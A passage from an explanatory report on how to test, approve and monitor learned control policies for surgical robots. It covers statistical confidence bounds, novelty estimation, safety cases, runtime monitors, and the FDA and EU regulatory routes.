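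The human rates cover the whole operation, including the dissection, in which surgeons often lose track of the anatomy. A standard of 0.3% would be too lenient for a robot that only clips and cuts, as SRT-H did.

### From one task to the whole sequence

Kim and colleagues point out that the probability of failure grows with the length of a procedure. If each of the 17 clipping and cutting tasks succeeds 99% of the time and the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing them all is

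$$0.99^{17} \approx 84\%$$

False alarms add up over a sequence of tasks in the same way. For the whole sequence to succeed 99.7% of the time, each task would have to succeed 99.98% of the time.

A laboratory could make the SRT-H result look stronger by counting tasks instead of gallbladders. Eight gallbladders with 17 tasks each give 136 successes in a row, which puts the lower bound on the success rate at 97.8% per task. But all 17 tasks must succeed for each gallbladder, so the lower bound per gallbladder is $0.978^{17}$, or 69%, the same as before.

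Testing the tasks separately gives no advantage. If each task succeeds in all 20 of its tests, the probability of that result is the success rate of the whole sequence raised to the power of 20. The lower bound for the sequence's success rate is therefore 86%, the same as after 20 successful complete runs. The calculation assumes that one task doesn't affect the next. In a real operation, a clip placed slightly too high leaves less room for the scissors, and separate tests that each start from a tidy arrangement would miss this problem.

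### Whether future cases resemble the tested ones

All these bounds assume that the test cases are independent random draws from the patients the robot will later treat. Salako and Muhammad call the equivalent assumption for self-driving cars "only approximate, at best".

In the *SurgVIL* needle experiment, ACT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the practice pad, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 97% for its success rate. That was a reasonable estimate for the pad, but it did not apply to pig tissue, where the policy succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials.

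Excluding cases has a similar but smaller effect. If the eight test gallbladders were selected like those in SRT-H's training recordings, which left out the 10% or so with unusual anatomy, the 69% bound applies only to the other 90%. If the robot always failed on the excluded anatomy, the bound for all pigs would fall to 62%.

Independence can fail too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. All four rabbit operations took place on one day. A standard formula shows how much repeated trials on the same animal are worth. With $n$ trials in total, $m$ on each animal, and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes on the same animal, the effective number of trials is

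$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a robot performs 20 trials on each of five animals, and outcomes within the same animal have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 trials provide about as much information as 9.5 independent ones. If none of the 100 caused an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be roughly 27%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent trials would give. A laboratory therefore learns more by spreading the same number of trials across more animals.

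### Estimating how often something new will appear

A laboratory can't list the situations it has never encountered, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once in $n$ cases, the estimated chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is

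$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a hospital records 200 gallbladder removals, and surgeons sort them into kinds by the arrangement of the tubes, the degree of inflammation and any complication. If twelve kinds appear only once, an estimated 12/200, or 6%, of future operations would be of a kind that the recordings don't contain.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 200 operations in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. It will be missing only for the 12 operations whose kind appears once, so the removed operation is of a new kind 12 times out of 200.

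The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error can be as high as about $0.62/n$. That is a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points with 200 operations, nearly as large as the estimate itself, and up to 1.8 points with 2,000.

The result also depends on how finely the surgeons sort the cases. The estimate is zero if they put all 200 operations into one kind and 100% if they treat every patient as unique. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in recordings of everyday activities from wearable sensors. Sorting the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well increased the kinds of situation from 14 to 78, and more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, about 95% fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

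The 95% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a robot can perform well with few examples, as SRT-H did with the red dye. For a surgical robot, it is useful to separate two kinds of situation only if the robot should act differently in them. An artery across the duct would count as a separate kind, but a slightly paler liver would not.

The estimate becomes more informative when combined with injury rates. Using invented numbers, suppose that a robot injures 0.1% of patients in familiar situations and 5% in unseen ones, and that unseen ones make up 6% of operations. The overall rate is then

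$$0.94 \times 0.1\% + 0.06 \times 5\% \approx 0.39\%$$

The robot's total injury rate of about 0.39% is above the surgeons' 0.3%, and about three quarters of the injuries come from the 6% of situations that are unfamiliar. Halving the injury rate in familiar situations would reduce the total only to 0.35%. If a monitor stopped the robot safely in half of the unfamiliar situations, the total would fall to about 0.24%.

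### Choosing difficult cases on purpose

Random testing mostly covers ordinary patients. If 10% of patients have a severely inflamed gallbladder, 1,000 random operations will include only about 100 such patients. If no injuries occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is about 0.3% for all patients but 3% for those with severe inflammation.

In stratified testing, the laboratory decides in advance how many cases to take from each group. With 500 operations on inflamed gallbladders and 500 on others, again with no injuries, the bound for the inflamed group falls to 0.6%. The bound for all patients rises to about 0.54%, because the test now includes fewer of the common cases. This may be worthwhile if most of the danger is in the inflamed group.

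Results from deliberately difficult cases need weighting before anyone can compare them with a hospital's injury rate. If $w_i$ is the share of patients in group $i$ and $q_i$ is the injury rate there, the overall rate is

$$q = \sum_i w_i q_i$$

Suppose a robot aims at the wrong tube in six of 60 tests in which an artery crosses the duct. If 2% of patients have this anatomy, these errors add 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate of such errors. If 4% do, they add 0.4. The laboratory therefore needs good data on how common the anatomy is as well as on how the robot handles it. Patient groups that nobody thought of get no weight in this calculation, so stratified testing can't replace an estimate of how likely unseen kinds of case are.

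### What earlier evidence is worth

Some evidence about a robot usually exists before its final test, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the results of new trials. The calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible success rate, and updates it with the results. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, eight successes in eight trials give a 95% probability that the true rate is above 72%. If the prior also counts 20 successes in a simulator as equivalent to real ones, the same eight trials give a 95% probability that the true rate is above 90%.

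All of that difference comes from the assumption about the simulator. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, conclusions depend heavily on the prior. It recommends conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

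Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied this method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Before any testing, they assumed 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They then calculated the confidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raised it to about 89.9%.

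In this example, 1,000 old scenarios counted as much as about 120 new ones. That ratio depends on the assumed numbers and wouldn't carry over to surgery, but the calculation gives old evidence partial weight instead of counting it in full or discarding it. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving barely raises confidence in summer driving. Both results depend mostly on the starting assumption of 80%.

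When a surgical robot moves to a new hospital, the patients, the endoscopes and the way surgeons expose the tubes can all differ. The change may well be for the worse, which would make it hard to defend the assumption that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one.

A software update raises a different problem because it changes the robot itself. Retraining can alter every number in the network, including those behind movements that used to work. Changing the settings can also matter, as it did in the rabbit team's simulator when the same network replanned more often. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. Until there is a method for handling them, a laboratory could repeat a fixed set of difficult cases after each update. This would detect a large loss of skill, but it couldn't restore a bound that took 1,000 operations to establish.

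### Comparing the robot with surgeons on the same cases

Published injury rates are a convenient standard, but they come from patients outside the trials. The dispute over today's surgeon-controlled robots shows the problem. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compared 25,084 patients whose gallbladders were removed with robotic assistance with about a million who had ordinary keyhole surgery. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair occurred in 0.7% of the robot-assisted group and 0.2% of the ordinary keyhole group.

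There were enough operations to rule out chance as the cause of the higher bile duct injury rate in the robot group, but the number of operations could not show what the cause was. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* suggests two possible explanations, that the robot group included harder cases and that many surgeons were still learning. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* supports the second. It estimates that surgeons need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of keyhole surgery, and 87% of the surgeons in its data had done fewer than ten. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites later series with experienced surgeons in which major injuries occurred in at most 0.1% of operations.

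Giving the robot and the surgeons the same cases would remove most of this doubt. Both can operate on identical copies of a phantom, so the comparison needs fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. Only pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better.

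Comparing the robot with surgeons on matched pairs of cases helps little when harms are rare. If the robot and the surgeons each injured 0.3% of patients, 1,000 pairs would contain about six with an injury on one side, and the other 994 would reveal almost nothing about which was safer. A patient's gallbladder can be removed only once, so a clinical trial would have to assign patients at random to the robot or a surgeon. Such a trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the robot doubles the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

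Detecting a difference in more common errors takes far fewer cases. If surgeons placed an instrument on the wrong tube in 10% of difficult cases and the robot did so in 20%, about 200 cases in each group would give the same chance of detecting the difference. But an error that somebody corrects in time isn't an injury, and a robot could make fewer small errors than a surgeon but more of the disastrous ones.

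Software could also compute its next movement during ordinary operations while the surgeon keeps control. Researchers could then compare its decisions with the surgeon's on the same patient, including where to cut, without exposing anyone to the robot's mistakes. Like offline error, though, this comparison couldn't show what happens after the robot's own first mistake.

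## What regulators and a safety case require before the first patients

As of October 2026, no regulator is known to have cleared a learned policy that moves instruments in soft-tissue surgery, and nobody has published a trial of one in people. In September, Nordqvist cited a May review which found that the most advanced demonstrations were confined to removed tissue and animals. A developer needs permission to run a first human study and, later, to sell the robot. Both permissions depend on evidence that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. For a learned policy, that evidence also has to cover situations missing from its training.

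### From a stated use to a list of hazards

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets the order of work. The manufacturer writes down the intended use and any misuse it can foresee, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, adds controls, tests them and judges the risk that remains. Risk here combines how severe a harm is with how probable it is, and engineers often split the probability into two parts:

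$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as a clip applier closing on the main bile duct. $P_2$ is the probability that this situation harms the patient, which is lower if somebody notices the clip and removes it in time.

ISO 14971 ranks the possible risk controls, starting with removing the hazard from the design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For example, building the robot without scissors removes the hazard of it cutting the wrong duct. An interlock that keeps the jaws open until the surgeon approves is a protective measure, while an instruction to watch the robot closely is only a warning. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to set its own criteria and defend them.

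IEC 80601-2-77 adds safety requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados et al., 2026) calls it a promising step but says that standards still lag behind the technology. Most soft-tissue robots count as medical electrical devices rather than true robots, on the grounds that they aren't programmable and can't act by themselves, but a robot that runs a policy can act by itself.

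Suppose a developer wants approval for a single task, clipping the cystic duct. A cautious intended use might cover adults having a planned gallbladder removal. The surgeon does the dissection, confirms the critical view of safety and marks the duct on the screen. The robot places three clips on the marked duct, and the surgeon cuts it. The intended use would exclude acutely inflamed gallbladders, arteries that cross the duct and ducts too wide for the clips.

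### A safety case for clipping the cystic duct

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues call it the most widely used way of deciding whether an autonomous system is safe enough. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until a test can support each one. Every learned component gets its own safety requirements, based on how it could contribute to a hazard.

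The main claim here would be that the robot can clip the duct, within the stated use, at an acceptable risk of injury. The table briefly illustrates the supporting claims and is not a published safety case.

| Hazard | Main control | Evidence before the first patient | Depends on recognising novelty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot aims at the wrong duct | The jaws stay locked open until the surgeon confirms the target | Tests of how often surgeons catch a wrong target, including when the right duct is hidden | Partly |
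| The clip closes around only part of the duct | The surgeon inspects the clip from a second angle before cutting | Leak tests under pressure on removed tissue | Hardly |
| The jaws pull on the duct or crush it | Caps on speed and force | Force measurements on tissue of varying stiffness | No |
| The camera image freezes | A dedicated check stops the arm if the image stops changing | Injected faults | No, because the designers foresaw it |
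| Blood or bile hides the duct during the approach | A monitor raises an alarm, the arm backs away and the surgeon takes over | Staged bleeding on removed tissue, then live animals | Yes |
| The anatomy is outside the stated use and the surgeon hasn't noticed | The same monitor stops the robot before the jaws reach the duct | Unusual anatomy that the monitor's developers have never seen | Yes |

The first row is weaker than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot aims at the wrong duct in 1% of operations and that surgeons miss 5% of wrong targets. If the two errors are independent, a clip closes on the wrong duct in 0.05% of operations. But the anatomy that misleads the robot may also mislead the surgeon, as in the injuries that Way and colleagues analysed. If half of the robot's wrong aims happen in such patients, and surgeons miss 80% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall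 miss rate is 42.5%. A clip then closes on the wrong duct in about 0.43% of operations, more than eight times as often. Before multiplying the two error rates, a developer should measure how often the errors occur together.

### How good the monitor has to be

In the last two rows, the argument fails if the monitor fails. Let $u$ be the share of operations in which something novel and dangerous happens during clipping, $d$ the share of these events that the monitor detects in time, and $h$ the chance of injury when it misses one. The injury rate from missed events is

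$$u\,(1-d)\,h$$

In ISO 14971 terms, $u(1-d)$ is $P_1$, the probability of a hazardous situation, and $h$ is $P_2$, the probability that it leads to harm. Surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in about 0.1% of planned operations. Clipping is only one part of the operation, so a developer might allow injuries from missed events at a tenth of that rate, or 0.01%. If $u$ is 2% and $h$ is 10%, the monitor then has to detect at least 95% of the events.

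FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of failures with its wrist camera, which would give an injury rate of about 0.009% and just meet the target. With the fixed camera, whose view is closer to an endoscope's, it detected 46.2%, which would give an injury rate of about 0.11%, higher than the surgeons' rate for the whole operation. Neither detection rate was measured on real tissue, so a safety case for patients couldn't simply reuse it.

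Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements, such as a stated false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". For example, the clipping robot could be required to detect 95% of bleeding events before the jaws touch the duct, with false alarms in at most 5% of normal operations. Showing that detection rate with 95% confidence would take 59 staged bleeds without a miss, or 93 with one miss. Other kinds of event would need their own tests.

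They also distinguish two designs of detector. A filter is part of the learned model, so its performance is closely tied to the model's. A wrapper is a second algorithm around the model, and its output can be independent of the model's. Disagreement within an ensemble of policies is closer to a filter, while FoMo-FD, which has its own network, is closer to a wrapper. Independence helps the safety case because an error that all the policies share needn't affect the wrapper, but it is only partial if the wrapper and the policies learned from the same recordings.

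The training data has to support the argument as well. Hodge and colleagues list four properties to check, and the gallbladder recordings behind SRT-H show how the check might go:

- **Completeness.** The recordings leave out the roughly 10% of pig tissue with unusual anatomy. That is acceptable only if the stated use excludes such anatomy too.
- **Relevance.** Data from outside the intended conditions shouldn't be in the training set. Pig tissue on a bench is itself outside the conditions of an operation on a person.
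- **Accuracy.** The team edited the jaw angles so that the scissors appeared to close, which a developer would have to justify.
- **Balance.** One person recorded about 94% of the demonstrations.

This suggests that a developer couldn't use the dataset, which was made for research, as the main evidence for a clinical robot. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify the finished model, using data that its developers didn't have during training.

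### Permission for a first human study

In the United States, a developer can test an uncleared robot on patients under an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study, and patients must consent. A first clipping robot would suit an early feasibility study, an FDA category for devices whose design may still change. These studies usually start with fewer than ten patients. In the European Union (EU), the developer would need authorisation from a national authority and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee.

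The FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo, a robot that surgeons control, in December 2025 after an exemption study called Expand URO (Urology Times, 2026). That study could test whether surgeons operate well with the robot. A study of a learned policy would also have to test the policy's decisions.

The closest case so far to a learned policy operating on a person may be a cataract robot. American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports that a team replaced the lenses of ten patients using Polaris, made by Horizon Surgical Systems, with a surgeon seated at its controls. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* adds that AI identifies tissue inside the eye and guides the arms. That guidance could range from enforcing a boundary around delicate tissue to running a learned policy, so the trial isn't evidence that a learned policy has operated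 on a person.

### Supervised first cases and the IDEAL stages

The IDEAL framework sets out how to introduce a new surgical technique in stages. A group of 81 researchers from 12 countries adapted it for surgical robots, including increasingly autonomous ones, and clinicians at UCLH, a London hospital trust, helped lead the work (UCLH, 2024). The framework is guidance and doesn't replace a regulator's approval. The right-hand column of the table applies each stage to the clipping robot.

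| Stage | Usual study | Question for the clipping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The first patient or first few patients | Can it clip a duct in a living person if the surgeon approves each clip? |
| Development | A small group, while the team still changes the device | Which patients trigger alarms, and does handover work? |
| Exploration | More patients, surgeons and hospitals | Do its skill and its monitor carry over to a new hospital? |
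| Assessment | A comparative trial, usually randomised | Do patients do at least as well as with a surgeon alone? |
| Long-term monitoring | Registries and routine records | Do rare injuries appear, or does performance decline? |

In the first cases, the surgeon would probably approve each clip and be able to stop the arm at once. This protects patients but makes the robot's own performance harder to measure. Suppose the robot places 30 clips in ten patients, and the surgeon first has to correct its aim for four of them. A report of "30 clips out of 30" would be true, even though the policy alone had chosen a wrong target 13% of the time. The study should therefore record every correction and what the robot would have done without it. The results would apply only to a supervised robot, and ten operations without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about 26%.

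During the development stage, engineers will want to retrain the policy after a bad case. If they do so after the fifth patient, the first five results and the next five come from different policies, and pooling all ten would not measure the performance of either one.

Jacobs argues that, before consenting, patients must know who or what is performing the operation and who is accountable. Granados and colleagues want patients to consent separately to the AI's part in the operation and to any reuse of their data, so that a patient could accept the robot without letting the company train on the recording.

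### The American routes to market

The United States has three main routes to market for a medical device. In a 510(k) notification, the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices with low to moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to class III, the highest-risk class. The manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness directly, normally with clinical trials.

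Granados and colleagues write that surgical robots currently use the first two routes and that most are in class II, for moderate risk. They expect robots with more autonomy may have to move to class III. They warn of "predicate creep", in which a manufacturer adds significant features to an existing device and still claims equivalence. They cite a study in which recalls of AI-enabled devices largely involved recent products with poor clinical validation, often cleared through 510(k).

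A clipping policy would be hard to present as equivalent to the da Vinci, because a surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci, while the policy would generate its own. De Novo seems possible if the surgeon confirms each clip, and premarket approval seems more likely if nobody does. A device that gets through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later robots, so a second company could claim equivalence to the first clipping robot, and a third could add cutting. Whether each addition gets a new clinical trial would depend on how strictly the FDA defines the original device.

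### The European rules and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess a surgical robot before it can go on sale. Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. One rule puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. Closed-loop systems are an example given in the rule. A robot that identifies a duct and then decides where to clip it might come under this rule, though a manufacturer could argue that recognising anatomy isn't diagnosis.

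The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The manufacturer has to manage risks, show that its training data is suitable, keep automatic logs, and let a person oversee and interrupt the system. It could use much of the same evidence in its safety case.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, which already fall under EU product law, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The plan for medical devices could still change, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly. The Medical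 Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### Changing the policy after approval

Regulators also have to decide which updates to a robot's control policy need a new review. Granados and colleagues report that the vast majority of approved AI software in the United States has locked weights, meaning the numbers in the network stay fixed unless the manufacturer submits a change.

The FDA can now authorise some device changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The agency reviews it with the original application, whichever of the three routes the device takes. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA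 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

For the clipping robot, a plan might cover retraining on images from a new endoscope. The developer would commit to repeating a fixed set of difficult tests, recalibrating the monitor on the new policy's rollouts, and withdrawing the update if the test results or the monitor's performance got worse. The plan would not cover extending the robot to cutting or to patients with inflamed gallbladders, because changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a manufacturer specifies at the first assessment.

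A robot that keeps learning by itself in the hospital would go much further. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) reports that broader FDA guidance on the full life cycle of AI devices was still a draft in May 2026.

There is a reasonable case for letting policies change. Hodge and colleagues stress that a system's surroundings change throughout its life, so a locked policy can become unsafe even if it stays the same. Granados and colleagues suggest refining a general model for each place, because models tailored to a local population usually do better there. For a surgical robot, however, separate local versions would split up the evidence. If 50 hospitals share one policy and do 20 operations each without an injury, the 1,000 operations put an upper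 bound of about 0.3% on its injury rate. If every hospital has its own version, and nobody can justify pooling the results, the bound for each is about 14%. Planned updates, shared by all hospitals and tested before release, seem better for now.

### Monitoring robots in use

A safety case has to stay true after approval. Hodge and colleagues say the system should log any evidence that it has broken its safety requirements, because such evidence would invalidate the safety case's argument. For the clipping robot, this evidence would include a clip on an artery that crossed the duct, even if the patient recovered well.

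Granados and colleagues note criticism that the American and British databases for reporting device problems don't capture failures specific to AI. They want new categories, such as a gradual loss of performance and security weaknesses, as well as spot checks by regulators. Jacobs points out that robotic systems record every movement and the length of the operation, but not later complications or long-term outcomes. Most bile duct injuries are discovered after the operation, so somebody has to link the logs to patient records for weeks or months afterwards.

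The monitor's alarms may reveal a problem before anyone is injured. Suppose the developer has shown that the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of normal operations, and a new hospital has 12 alarms in its first 100 operations. If the true rate were still 5%, 12 or more would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The hospital could pause the robot and look for a cause, such as a different endoscope. This wouldn't work for changes the monitor can't detect, and a low number of alarms could also mean that the monitor has stopped working.

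Hospitals may also use a robot outside its stated use. According to Granados and colleagues, the FDA has already cautioned providers that offered robotic mastectomy without evidence that patients survived as long as after non-robotic surgery. An autonomous robot could enforce some of its own limits, for example by not starting until the surgeon has confirmed the critical view, though it would have to rely on the surgeon's answer.

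### Who is responsible, and whether the rules fit

If a robot puts a clip on the wrong duct, the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer might be responsible. Jacobs wants responsibility settled before an accident, with standards comparable to those in aviation. Nordqvist reports that a 2026 white paper from SAGES, an American surgical society, names clinicians, healthcare systems and AI developers as parties who could share liability.

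Granados and colleagues prefer that the AI offer several next steps, each with a probability of a good outcome, and that the surgeon select one. They argue that this makes liability clear. It does in principle, but it could also shift blame to a surgeon who had a few seconds to judge a recommendation. They acknowledge that evaluating an AI's decision takes substantial expertise, and policies such as ACT don't provide that probability to judge by. If the screen highlights the wrong duct and the surgeon approves it, the system and the surgeon have both contributed to the error, and the courts will need logs that show what the surgeon saw.

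Opinions also differ on how far the rules need to change. Granados and colleagues call for a comprehensive overhaul of standards and regulatory frameworks. Nordqvist describes a more gradual course, in which developers face a narrower validation problem as long as the software has a defined task and the surgeon keeps direct control. The FDA's change control plans fit the gradual approach because they work within existing regulatory routes.

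The existing rules probably work for the clipping robot described here, since they already let a regulator demand a hazard analysis, a supervised trial and limits on use. They are less suited to a robot that takes over most of the operation one step at a time, because each application could look like a small change. Requiring the whole safety case to be renewed whenever the robot takes over another decision from the surgeon would solve much of this problem.

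New kinds of evidence could make approval easier, but some are poorly suited to evaluating learned policies. Granados and colleagues expect simulated trials to expand and studies of existing patient records to replace some randomised trials. Records of surgeons' operations don't include the outcomes of movements that only the robot would make, so the first evidence in people about those movements will have to come from supervised operations.
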